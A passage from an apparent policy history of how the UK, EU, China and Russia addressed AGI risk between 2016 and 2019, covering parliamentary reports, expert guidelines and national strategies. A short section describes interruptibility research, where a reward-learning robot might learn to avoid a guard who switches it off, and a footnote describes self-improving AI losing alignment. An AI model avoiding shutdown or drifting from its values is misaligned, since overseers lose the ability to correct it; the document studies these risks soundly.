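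Chris Green, a Conservative MP, raised value alignment by name. Cotton-Barratt replied that people were still building research agendas. He said that reasonable people disagreed about whether alignment would be easy or hard, so the government should not assume it was easy. The government could fund academics to work on the question or study it internally, he suggested. His proposals would have cost little and were close to what Bostrom and Soares asked of the White House that summer.

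### A commission like Warnock's

The Future of Humanity Institute also submitted written evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, who led an inquiry into the ethics of in-vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s. Warnock's inquiry is an attractive precedent because it dealt with a technology that worried people on moral grounds and led to a permanent regulator.

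Jennings, who expected no trouble from AGI in his lifetime, had praised the same precedent at the hearing. He contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where he thought nobody had engaged the public early enough. The idea therefore appealed both to people who worried about AGI and to people who worried about a backlash against AI. Cotton-Barratt was less insistent on a new body. When Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, asked whether AI needed its own ethics council in addition to the one planned for data science, Cotton-Barratt said that the data council might be about right for now and that the question might need revisiting in a few years.

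The committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would include philosophers, lawyers and members of the public as well as engineers. It would examine "recent and potential developments", establish principles and hold a wide public dialogue. It would also advise ministers on "any regulation required on limits to its progression", where "its" refers to AI. Read literally, this would let the commission propose limits on what AI systems can do. The committee probably did not intend this, since it had just written that it was too soon for sector-wide regulation.

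The committee wrote very little about AGI itself. In an early paragraph, it explained that general AI does not yet exist and that people disagree about when it might come, or whether it is possible at all. It then quoted an article by the physicist Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, who warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". The committee neither endorsed nor answered this warning, and turned to robots in the next paragraph. The report counts as acknowledging a risk on the six-label scale, but only through this quotation.

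The committee quoted Cotton-Barratt several times, on Go, on patients' records and on Britain's lead in studying the implications of AI. It left out his dates, his advice on durable rules and his account of alignment research.

A section headed "Safety and Control" retains more of the technical case. A network of robotics researchers had told the committee that verifying autonomous systems was "extremely challenging" because they were increasingly designed to learn and improve themselves while in use. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, saw "no clear paths" to verifying them. The committee added that DeepMind was reportedly working with Oxford academics on a "kill switch", which would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid interruption.

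This research deals with a side effect of learning from rewards. For example, a delivery robot might earn a point for each parcel, while a guard switches it off whenever it rolls into the car park. Being switched off means it earns fewer points, so it may learn to keep away from the guard. The research aims to let the guard keep switching the robot off without teaching it to stay away. This is a small-scale version of the shutdown problem in Bostrom's argument. The committee mentioned the research in one sentence, as an example of progress in testing, and did not explain why a machine would learn to avoid its overseers.

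The committee most strongly criticised the government's record on digital skills and robotics. The government had still not published its Digital Strategy, due in January 2016, or set up the robotics leadership council it had promised in March 2015. WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) carries the committee's press release, in which Tania Mathias, the interim chair, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*.

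### The government's answer and its own plans

The official list of publications for the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* includes a letter of 21 October 2016 from the Alan Turing Institute about the proposed commission. The government replied to the committee on 16 January 2017. The next day, the Royal Society (2017) published a comment by Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who were leading a project on data governance. They welcomed the government's signal that it would "draw on expertise" to find the best principles and the soundest regulation. This was a much weaker commitment than creating a standing commission, and the bodies that ministers announced over the following year were not the one proposed.

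The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recorded the government's assurance that British forces would always keep their weapons systems under human control. This assurance covered only the armed forces. The government had also told a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that it was not convinced of the need for new rules on autonomous weapons. Article 36 wanted officials to explain what form human control would take. Moyes told MPs that it could mean anything from choosing one target to releasing a weapon over a wide area with a list of target types.

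Civilian AI policy in 2017 focused on growth. The government commissioned a review from Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the company BenevolentAI. In October they made 18 recommendations for making Britain the best place in the world for businesses that develop AI. A Lords committee later summarised the recommendations as covering skills, the adoption of AI, data and research capacity. Civil servants staffed the review, but Hall and Pesenti wrote as independent reviewers. With a brief focused on growth, they had little reason to discuss AGI.

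The government's Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017 made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". It defined AI as technology able to perform tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and gave visual perception, speech recognition and language translation as examples. In 2017 a separate narrow system performed each of these tasks. An AI Sector Deal with industry followed in April 2018.

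### The Lords report of 2018

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, appointed its own committee, the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, in June 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it. The committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions before publishing its report, *AI in the UK*, on 16 April 2018. Its members also visited DeepMind and met academics in Cambridge from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades.

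In its summary the committee wrote that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Its members had discussed superintelligent machines, but they believed the real opportunities and risks to be "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The summary and the first two chapters contain these statements about general AI:

| Place in the report | What the committee wrote | Evidence it cited there |
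|---|---|---|
| Summary | Superintelligence is a prospect that the members discussed, but the real risks are more ordinary | None |
| Chapter 1, on categories of AI | AGI would have all the intellectual capacities of a person and might surpass them; there has been "little to no progress" towards it; "AI" in the report means narrow AI unless the text says otherwise | Written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist |
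| Chapter 1, on history | In 1973 an official inquiry under James Lighthill doubted that general-purpose AI would come in the twentieth century, if at all | The Lighthill report |
| Chapter 2, on public attitudes | Witnesses said that films and the press drew attention to remote threats, such as superintelligence, and away from immediate ones | Written evidence from John Naughton and Toby Walsh |

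On the six-label scale these passages define AGI and, politely, dismiss the danger.

Naughton is a professor of the public understanding of technology, and Walsh is the AI researcher who had objected to the sampling in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their complaint was part of a larger argument about who had misled the public. Many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting, and feared that AI would meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops. Other witnesses blamed the researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants. The historian David Edgerton told the committee not to assume that stories about AI "will reflect what will come to pass".

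The committee concluded that the government should explain the risks of AI, and should not interfere in how journalists report on it or promote an entirely positive view of it, although some researchers had wanted better publicity.

Researchers who study long-term dangers also submitted evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wrote a submission with help from five colleagues there and elsewhere, and opened it with the benefits that AI could bring. The Leverhulme centre sent a separate submission. The committee used work by such researchers on nearer-term dangers. It quoted the Leverhulme centre on algorithms that tailor political messages to individual voters. It also cited a report by 26 experts, which the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had helped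 to produce, on the danger of fraudulent emails written by machine.

### Whether the Lords chose well

There were good reasons for the committee's choice. The systems in use in 2018 were narrow, but they were already reading X-rays and blocking bank cards, and a biased or faulty system harms people whether or not AGI ever arrives. The history of the field also gave reason for caution, since some experts in the 1960s had promised machine intelligence within a generation, and two slumps followed. In a footnote, the committee accepted that later accounts had exaggerated the early hype and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate predictions.

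Some of the committee's proposals would also have helped to address the risks of more advanced systems. It wanted companies to make their systems easier to understand, and warned that regulators might otherwise have to prohibit opaque AI in sensitive areas of life. It asked research funders to require applicants to show they understood how others might misuse their work. It also called for a global summit to agree norms for the design, development, regulation and deployment of AI. The White House had similarly argued that good policy would be nearly the same whether or not a government was worried about AGI.

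The committee's reasons for setting superintelligence aside are less convincing. It cited a single written submission for the claim of "little to no progress". The claim was a reasonable description of 2018, but it is weak evidence about later decades. The committee itself described how machines had learned within ten years to recognise objects and faces, which earlier computing had failed to do. Other abilities might also arrive suddenly after a long wait.

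The committee also gave too little support for the argument that attention to superintelligence distracts from immediate problems. In the passage on Naughton and Walsh, it gave no example of a problem that anyone had neglected for this reason. It might have found one, since ministers and journalists have limited time. But its report had room for chapters on data, jobs and health care, and a few pages on AGI would not have displaced them.

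It also mattered that the subject came up in a chapter on public attitudes, where the committee was asking whether people had the wrong idea of AI. Many surely did, but correcting that idea does not answer the argument about badly specified goals, which, as Soares had told the White House, has little to do with films.

Cotton-Barratt had already given the Commons a good answer to the claim that the threat was too remote. He agreed that AGI was probably decades off and that Parliament should not legislate for it, but he still wanted the government to pay for research because nobody knew how long alignment would take. The Lords could have accepted everything Wooldridge, Naughton and Walsh told them and still recommended that research.

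### The government's reply and the 2020 follow-up

Sam Gyimah and Margot James, the ministers for science and for the digital industries, sent Clement-Jones the government's reply in June 2018. In their covering letter, Gyimah and James (2018) called the Lords report "well-informed" and "responsibly sensitive" to the many implications of AI. The UK Government's *AI in the UK* (2018), the official page for the reply, gives its publication date as 28 June.

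WiredGov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) called the reply "broadly supportive". Ministers pointed to three new bodies: an AI Council, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Together, they were meant to address the Grand Challenge on AI and data and make Britain a global leader in the field. Judging by its name, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was the closest of the three to the commission that MPs had wanted in 2016.

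The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). Clement-Jones told the House that the committee's members had reached a "high degree of unanimity", so it is unlikely that a minority had pressed hard for more on superintelligence. Lord Henley, answering for the government, acknowledged that Clement-Jones had given ministers a mixed scorecard and said he hoped they had done "quite a lot more" since replying to the report. His evidence of progress included the choice of a chair for the AI Council, which the government had yet to set up.

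In December 2020, the House of Lords Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* (Hansard, 2022), a follow-up to the 2018 report. The government published its National AI Strategy the following year.

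## European Union bodies and member states, 2016–2020

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, warned in an official draft that humans might lose control of AI and that the survival of the species might be at stake. This was more than four months before the White House and the House of Commons committee published their reports. By the time Parliament voted in February 2017, all that remained of the warning was a remark that AI might one day surpass human intellectual capacity. In 2018 and 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote a longer warning and then cut it down to a footnote.

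### The Parliament's resolution on robots

Delvaux's main subject was liability. If a robot learns from its own experience and then injures somebody, the victim may be unable to prove that the manufacturer built it badly, and Delvaux wanted new rules on who should pay. The European Parliament's draft *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016) asked the Commission to propose legislation, because Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself. The draft opened with recitals, which are clauses beginning "whereas" that give Parliament's reasons, followed by numbered paragraphs containing the requests.

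Delvaux warned in the ninth recital that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. If nobody prepared for this, she wrote, people might be unable to control what they had made, and perhaps unable to decide their own future or to survive. The White House used similar language that October about people losing control of their destiny. Neither explained why a very capable machine would do harm. Delvaux's first recital mentioned Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, which probably did not help readers take the ninth seriously.

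Parliament adopted the final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February 2017. These are the passages that bear on the long term:

| Subject | Draft, 31 May 2016 | Resolution, 16 February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass human intellectual capacity | "within the space of a few decades" | "in the long-term" |
| Control | Without preparation, AI could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" | Cut from the recital; paragraph 3 calls it essential that people control intelligent machines "at all times" |
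| Survival | Humanity might lose the capacity "to ensure the survival of the species" | Cut from the recital |
| Long-term benefits | "potential for virtually unbounded prosperity" | Cut from the recital on benefits |
| Research programmes | Should include "short-term verification of the outcomes" | Should include research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" |

In the European Parliament's list of amendments from October 2016, seven members proposed changes to the warning, without attaching reasons. Four wanted to remove it. Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg proposed deleting the whole recital, while Axel Voss proposed keeping only the part about AI surpassing people. The English version of Voss's amendment ended mid-sentence, with AI surpassing human capacity "in a manner". The other three members kept the references to control and survival. Angel Dzhambazki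 and Notis Marias each proposed small qualifications, and Delvaux replaced "a few decades" with a vaguer "long-term perspective".

The committee's final version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), is dated 27 January and already has the short recital, so the warning was gone before the full Parliament voted. The wording seems to combine Voss's cut with Delvaux's vaguer date. The final resolution omits a different recital from the committee's report, which had suggested examining a tax on the work of robots.

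The committee seems to have removed speculation about the distant future, whether hopeful or frightening. Along with the warning, it cut the phrase "virtually unbounded prosperity", which industry had no reason to dislike, and a clause about robots that might become self-aware. There is some evidence that members may also have wanted to protect industry, since the final text adds several promises not to stifle innovation.

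The short recital states that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity, but not whether Parliament considered this a danger, an opportunity or a curiosity. On the six-label scale, only the draft it replaced acknowledged a risk.

Although Parliament dropped its explanation of the danger, it used the resolution to ask the Commission and the member states to stimulate research into long-term risks and to start a public dialogue as soon as possible. In the corresponding paragraph of the draft, Delvaux had asked for research programmes whose results could be checked in the short term. Bostrom had made a request similar to Parliament's to the White House, and Cotton-Barratt had made one to the House of Commons. Parliament's request does not count as a measure, because neither the Commission nor any government had a duty to act on it.

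Paragraph 3, on keeping control "at all times", is harder to believe. In a later recital, Parliament described robots whose ability to learn brings "a certain degree of unpredictability in their behaviour", but did not say how anyone could guarantee control over them. In the same month as Delvaux's draft, Jennings had told British MPs that engineers did not really know how to verify adaptive systems in general.

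Members agreed more easily about control over ordinary software. Max Andersson proposed a recital saying that automated decisions need safeguards and "the possibility of human control and verification", and Parliament adopted it word for word. Under such a rule, a council that used a program to rank housing applicants would have to let an official check and overturn the ranking.

The draft had also called for a European agency for robotics and AI, with its own budget and staff, and for annual reports to Parliament on the latest developments. This was the closest European equivalent to the White House's plan to watch for milestones, but the agency would have monitored applications of robotics, not progress towards AGI. In the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission only to "consider" designating an agency.

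### What the Commission's experts wrote in 2018

The Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and then recommendations on policy and investment for governments. The group had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. It published *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for public comment on 18 December 2018.

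Most of the draft deals with systems already in use. The first four entries in its list of "critical concerns" cover identification of people without their consent, machines that pass for human, scoring of citizens by public authorities, and autonomous weapons. The fifth and last, "Potential longer-term concerns", opens with a notice that this part had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on it.

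The experts accepted that all current AI was "domain-specific", meaning narrow, and that claims about the more distant future were speculative. They then named three developments that might do great harm, though all three still seemed very far off.

Artificial consciousness would be AI that has experiences of its own. The group worried that such systems might suffer in large numbers, or that people might have to grant them rights. It noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build artificial consciousness.

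An artificial moral agent would form its own judgments about right and wrong and act on them. For example, a care robot might decide that a patient should not have a cigarette. The group thought such agents would make it harder to hold people responsible for what machines did.

The third was unsupervised, recursively self-improving AGI. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence explained in a footnote that an AGI able to build a more powerful successor might "lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in. Nothing guarantees that a system's goals survive repeated redesign. The American research plan of 2016 had asked for value frameworks that self-modification could not alter, which are meant to solve this problem. The European footnote describes the danger more exactly than Delvaux's draft or the White House's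 page on superintelligence does.

The group proposed only that, because the potential harm was so great, Europe should keep these areas in mind and "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about them. Russell and colleagues had defended safety research in the same way, comparing it to fire insurance.

The passage has two weaknesses. The group wrote that the probability of such scenarios might be "very low", but stated in a footnote a few lines later that nobody can compute the probability of events this rare. If that is right, "very low" is a guess. The experts also grouped self-improving AGI with two other scenarios, including machine consciousness. This made the AGI argument easier to dismiss, because a reader who thinks machine consciousness is nonsense has a reason to reject the whole passage, even though the AGI argument does not depend on consciousness.

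Other relevant passages in the draft caused less trouble. In its discussion of human oversight, the group wrote that a system with more autonomy needs more testing and stricter governance. It added that AI must keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". This is very close to the problem of scalable oversight, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had named and Bostrom had put on his list for the White House. The group presented it as an ordinary engineering requirement.

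### How the passage became a footnote

The consultation lasted six weeks and drew comments from more than 500 people. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the expert group for the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the comments contradicted one another on several subjects. Smuha's "most blatant example" was whether to include AGI and artificial moral agents and, if so, how to describe them. According to Smuha, the group's members were divided in the same way.

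The final guidelines appeared on 8 April 2019 without the section on longer-term concerns. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reported that only a footnote remained. By their account, the footnote said that some members saw strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence as possible examples of long-term risks, while many others thought this unrealistic. The footnote reports the disagreement accurately but gives neither side's reasons. The explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its values was removed with the rest of the section.

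The most detailed public account of the drafting comes from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who belonged to the group. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. They held workshops and drew up a list. Industry representatives then pressed to remove the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" is in the final text. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, noted that an earlier, leaked draft had listed red lines where the first public version, in December, had "critical concerns".

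Klöver and Fanta counted 26 of the 52 members as coming from companies or their lobbying associations, and only four as experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, also thought industry had too much weight. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure that the red lines were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

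Industry pressure is a plausible explanation for the loss of the red lines, but it fits the long-term passage less well. Klöver and Fanta reported that the strongest resistance to that passage came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed in. The article quotes no response from either of them, and Smuha's account of the split names no individuals, so the claim about the threat rests on one report. It is believable, though, because companies had less reason to fight a request for research on distant risks than a ban on, say, automated face recognition, which would have cost them far more.

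Metzinger conceded that the scenarios were very improbable but argued that the group should not ignore them for that reason. The dispute was therefore partly about what belonged in the guidelines, which were a practical handbook with a checklist for developers and buyers. A hospital choosing software to read scans can do nothing about self-improving AGI. On this view, a request for research money belonged in the group's second document, which was addressed to governments. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the passage out of the guidelines. According to the footnote, many members also thought the scenarios were unrealistic, but the argument does not show that.

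In a newspaper article published with the guidelines, Metzinger called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they "ignore long-term risks". "Ignore" is a little too strong, given the footnote. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprinted extracts from the article, in which he also called the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on passages for the guidelines late in the drafting, but none made it into the final version.

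The group, not the Commission, wrote the guidelines, which were voluntary. The Commission welcomed them the same day. Its own white paper on AI, published on 19 February 2020, announced the regulatory framework that became the EU's AI Act. Two months later, two ethicists from the group said in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh made the same complaint to German readers in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, under a heading about whether the group's ethicists had been only a fig leaf.

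### A sceptic's case in a Parliament report

The footnote does not explain why many experts thought AGI was an unrealistic worry, but an earlier European Parliament report includes a sceptic's case. The Parliament's panel on science and technology published the report, *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, in March 2018. It grew out of a seminar in Brussels in October 2017 and has one chapter each by Metzinger, Haggstrom, Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Peter Bentley, an AI developer.

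Haggstrom's blog review of the report was not neutral, because he was attacking Bentley, a fellow contributor. Bentley had told the seminar that superintelligence was "not going to emerge". He argued, among other things, that developers cannot trust an intelligent system unless they test it on all the situations it is likely to meet. A machine that takes in 100 variables, each with ten possible values, has 10^100 possible combinations of inputs, more than anyone could ever try. Bentley held that the testing needed would grow so fast with a system's complexity that rapid progress towards superintelligence would be impossible.

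Haggstrom answered that no engineer tests everything. The makers of a word processor, for example, do not try every possible document before they sell it. This reply seems right, and Bentley's argument has a further problem. If full testing is impossible, a company might release a powerful system that it has only partly tested, so Bentley's point is more a reason to worry about advanced AI than a reason to think it will never exist.

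Bentley also wrote that there was no evidence that a superintelligent machine would ever wish to harm people. Haggstrom objected that Bentley had not addressed the argument that a machine may do harm in pursuit of almost any badly chosen goal, even though Bentley had heard him present it at the seminar and had cited his book on the subject. Haggstrom added that surveys showed AI experts were deeply divided. The other two chapters were less combative. Brundage argued that if an AI breakthrough went well, it might go extremely well, but did not predict that it would. Metzinger called for legislation on risks ranging from unemployment to machines capable of suffering.

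The Parliament had therefore published both sides of the argument at some length nine months before the expert group's draft. The arguments in Bentley's chapter were not strong, but they would have served the group's sceptics better than the word "unrealistic".

### What the Commission asked governments to write

Parliament's resolution and the experts' guidelines were advisory, so Parliament and the experts could mention extinction without committing themselves to anything. A ministry that mentions extinction in a spending plan is likely to be asked how much it intends to spend on preventing it.

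On 7 December 2018, eleven days before the draft guidelines came out, the Commission published a Coordinated Plan on AI with about 70 actions. According to *Investing in AI for social good* (Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés, 2022), its main request was that each member state produce a national strategy setting out levels of investment and how it would carry out its measures. The plan also covered computing skills in schools, retraining workers and ways of keeping AI specialists in Europe.

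Foffano and colleagues sorted the EU's recommendations into five areas: better public services, education, governance, cooperation between interested parties, and shared data and computing. They examined the investment plans in 15 European national strategies and found that these included money for socially useful purposes such as education. They thought governments underestimated other steps, such as dialogue among interested parties and a mix of disciplines in science and technology courses. Long-term safety is not one of the five areas, nor was it one of Kung's eight, so an official who followed the Commission's brief would have had no obvious heading for AGI.

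That is a reason to expect no discussion of strong AI in the strategies, but it is not proof. A strategy might discuss strong AI in its introduction but allocate no money to it, and that discussion would not show up in a study of budgets. The Commission's request also cannot explain every national text, because some governments had started earlier. In France, a 2017 parliamentary report aimed to demystify AI, and a report led by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, followed in 2018. Germany published its strategy in November 2018.

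Several governments also created bodies or schemes for AI ethics, some of which Smuha listed. Denmark's business ministry appointed an expert group on data ethics in March 2018. As part of its national strategy, Finland invited companies to commit publicly to ethical principles. Germany's parliament and federal government each set up a commission in late 2018. Data ethics mostly concerns systems that already handle people's records, and a company's public promise covers only what it makes and sells now, though a government could have asked any of these bodies about AGI.

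### Settling the question by definition

A government can leave AGI out of a plan without judging whether AGI matters, by defining AI to include only narrow systems. The House of Lords committee did this openly in its 2018 report, so its recommendations about AI were normally about narrow AI.

This is often sensible, because a plan needs a specific subject and officials buying translation software for the courts do not need a theory of superintelligence. Definitions also prevent confusion, since a minister who promises safe AI should make clear which systems the promise covers.

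An AI strategy that defines its scope as narrow systems can exclude AGI without anyone having judged it unlikely or harmless. No department is then responsible for AGI, and critics have no decision to challenge. The White House at least gave reasons for setting superintelligence aside, which Hibbard and others could dispute.

Definitions can also exclude things by accident. The European Parliament wanted a common definition of "smart autonomous robots", and one of the characteristics it listed was "at least a minor physical support", presumably a body of some kind. It also wanted a register of advanced robots. On the natural reading, a lawnmower that learns the shape of a garden might have to be registered, while a far more capable program running in a data centre would not. That limit was reasonable for a resolution about injuries and insurance, but it would be a bad one for a law about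 loss of control, because a program can move money or copy itself to another computer without a body.

The glossary of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence has a similar gap. It defined AI as "systems designed by humans" that pursue a complex goal, which, taken literally, excludes a system designed by another AI. The definition could be read to include such a system, since people designed the first machine in the chain and so, indirectly, all the others. The group clearly did not intend the exclusion, because the same draft describes such systems in a footnote on self-improving AGI. Still, a definition written for present technology can easily fail to cover later systems.

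A government can keep a narrow definition and avoid most of these problems if it also says when it will review it. The expert group called its draft "a living document" that would need regular updates as the technology changed. A national strategy could go further and name an event that would trigger a review, such as a single system learning many unrelated jobs without being rebuilt for each. The milestones in the White House report would have worked as triggers.

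## China, Russia, Japan, India and other strategies, 2017–2020

In their national plans, China and Russia both included AGI in the research they wanted the state to support, but wrote far less about what might happen if that research succeeded. India's officials defined superintelligence in one sentence and concentrated on uses of AI such as farming and health care. The clearest call for research on the dangers of AGI came from a group of Chinese institutes and universities, which had no power to require that research.

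### China's plan of July 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan) on 20 July 2017 and addressed it to every ministry and provincial government. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's best by 2020, make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, about $150 billion at 2017 exchange rates.

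Most of the plan deals with applications, including fisheries, elderly care, courts and the armed forces. But it also includes research goals well beyond what AI systems could do in 2017 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

The State Council's goals for 2030 include a major breakthrough in brain-inspired intelligence. Researchers would study how the brain encodes information, remembers, learns and reasons, and then build computing models and chips that work in similar ways. This could be a route to AGI, since the human brain is the only example of general intelligence available to study. But engineers also copy the brain to save electricity, and the State Council asked for energy-efficient chips in the same passage. It came closer to describing general AI when it asked for brain-inspired systems capable of "common sense reasoning", which the narrow systems of 2017 largely lacked.

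Another goal, set for hybrid intelligence, is learning and thinking that "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". In hybrid intelligence, people stay "in the loop" and the machine adds to what they can do, so this is not a plan to build superintelligence, though it looks like one out of context. For example, a radiologist working with a program that can only read scans may outperform any radiologist working alone, and the pair would then meet the goal.

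The plan's most direct reference to AGI is in a box of research topics, where the State Council listed mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the usual Chinese term for AGI. The reference is easy to miss in English. DigiChina translated the term as "common AI", while the Foundation for Law and International Affairs used "general artificial intelligence" in its translation of the State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). *Tongyong* can also mean "general-purpose", and the State Council used it elsewhere for computer chips, so it may have meant only AI methods with many uses. General AI was at most a minor research aim of the plan, since the item is the last of five topics in one entry of an eight-entry list and has no definition, deadline or budget.

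### What "controllable" meant in the Chinese plan

The State Council named four main risks: changes in employment, effects on law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. All four can arise from narrow AI systems. The council then called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI".

The phrase is broader than an engineer might expect, because it describes the development of the technology rather than the behaviour of a particular machine. In a later passage on supervision, the State Council wanted officials to keep AI's development within safe and controllable limits, and to watch its effects on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. In this sense, a ministry could lose control of AI if automation put millions of drivers out of work, even if every truck obeyed its operator. The Chinese word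 for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure", and DigiChina used both translations. The State Council did not discuss how people might control a system more capable than they are.

The State Council may have hinted at a risk from AGI once, in a passage on international cooperation that called for China to study major common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". Translators of Marx use the Chinese word for alienation, *yihua*, for the process by which things people make come to dominate them, so "robot alienation" could mean that robots escape their makers' control. It could also mean that robots estrange people from their work or from one another. The State Council did not explain the phrase, and it is too unclear to count as acknowledging a risk from AGI.

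The plan contains several tools that officials could have used to watch for AGI. The State Council ordered continuing forecasts of AI's development and an early-warning system for AI security. It also called for evaluations of AI systems' complexity, uncertainty and interpretability, meaning how well people can understand their decisions. A new advisory committee would study forward-looking strategic questions. An office in the Ministry of Science and Technology would carry out the plan, whereas the American research plan of 2016 named no agency to do its work on long-term safety. None of the Chinese duties mentions general AI, so none counts as a measure on the six-label scale.

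### Two sets of Chinese principles in 2019

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting. The last of the fifteen principles, "Long-term Planning", encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI, superintelligence and "augmented intelligence", which usually means machines that extend people's own abilities. It also calls for "strategic designs" to ensure that AI always benefits society and nature.

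Zeng and the other drafters did not explain how a superintelligent system might do harm, but they treated the question as a subject for scientists, which the House of Lords committee had declined to do a year earlier. In another principle, they asked researchers to keep improving the controllability of AI systems, and here the word does refer to the machine. They also wanted international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Soares had raised a similar concern with the White House when he suggested incentives for developers to cooperate.

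The principles were not government policy. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by the state news agency, attributed them to "a group of leading institutes and companies". The group included Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry alliance involving Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Packt Hub, a technology news site, noted that the science ministry and the city government backed the Beijing Academy. The signatories were therefore close to the state, and some were part of it, but they did not commit the government or themselves to pay for the research.

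On 17 June, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee published a more official text, a set of eight principles that appears in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The eighth principle, on "agile governance", ends with a request to keep researching and anticipating "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" and to ensure that AI always moves in a direction that benefits society.

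This is very close to the Beijing principle on long-term planning, which had appeared 23 days earlier. The committee may have adapted that principle, removing the words "AGI" and "superintelligence", or both groups may have worked from the same ideas. "Increasingly advanced AI" could also describe a slightly better translation program, so a reader who had not seen the Beijing text might not think of AGI, and the phrase acknowledges a risk only on a generous reading.

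Accounts of the committee's standing differ. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019), from the state broadcaster CGTN, called it the "AI branch of the Chinese government" and dated its creation to February 2019. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the principles as enacted by the central government. The principles are best understood as official guidance from appointed experts, although "enacted" makes them sound like law. The committee wrote about what developers and others "should" do, set no penalties, and gave no agency the job of studying future risks.

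China's 2017 plan, its most official AI document, has only an obscure phrase that might refer to loss of control. The expert committee referred to future risks in general terms, and the institutes with the least authority mentioned superintelligence by name. As in the EU, advisers could mention remote dangers more freely than a ministry could.

### Russia's strategy of October 2019

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy by decree on 10 October 2019. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy describes the systems of the time as "weak" AI, able to solve only highly specialized problems. Strong AI, which the strategy equates with AGI, would think as people do, handle many kinds of problem and adapt to changing conditions.

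Russia was unusually direct about wanting to build it. Under paragraph 30, basic research must aim at fundamentally new results, "including the creation of artificial general intelligence". The paragraph also sets priorities for basic research:

- Researchers should simulate how living things make decisions, including groups such as a bee swarm or an ant hill.
- They should work on systems that teach themselves and adapt to new objectives.
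- They should develop systems that break a difficult task into parts without help.

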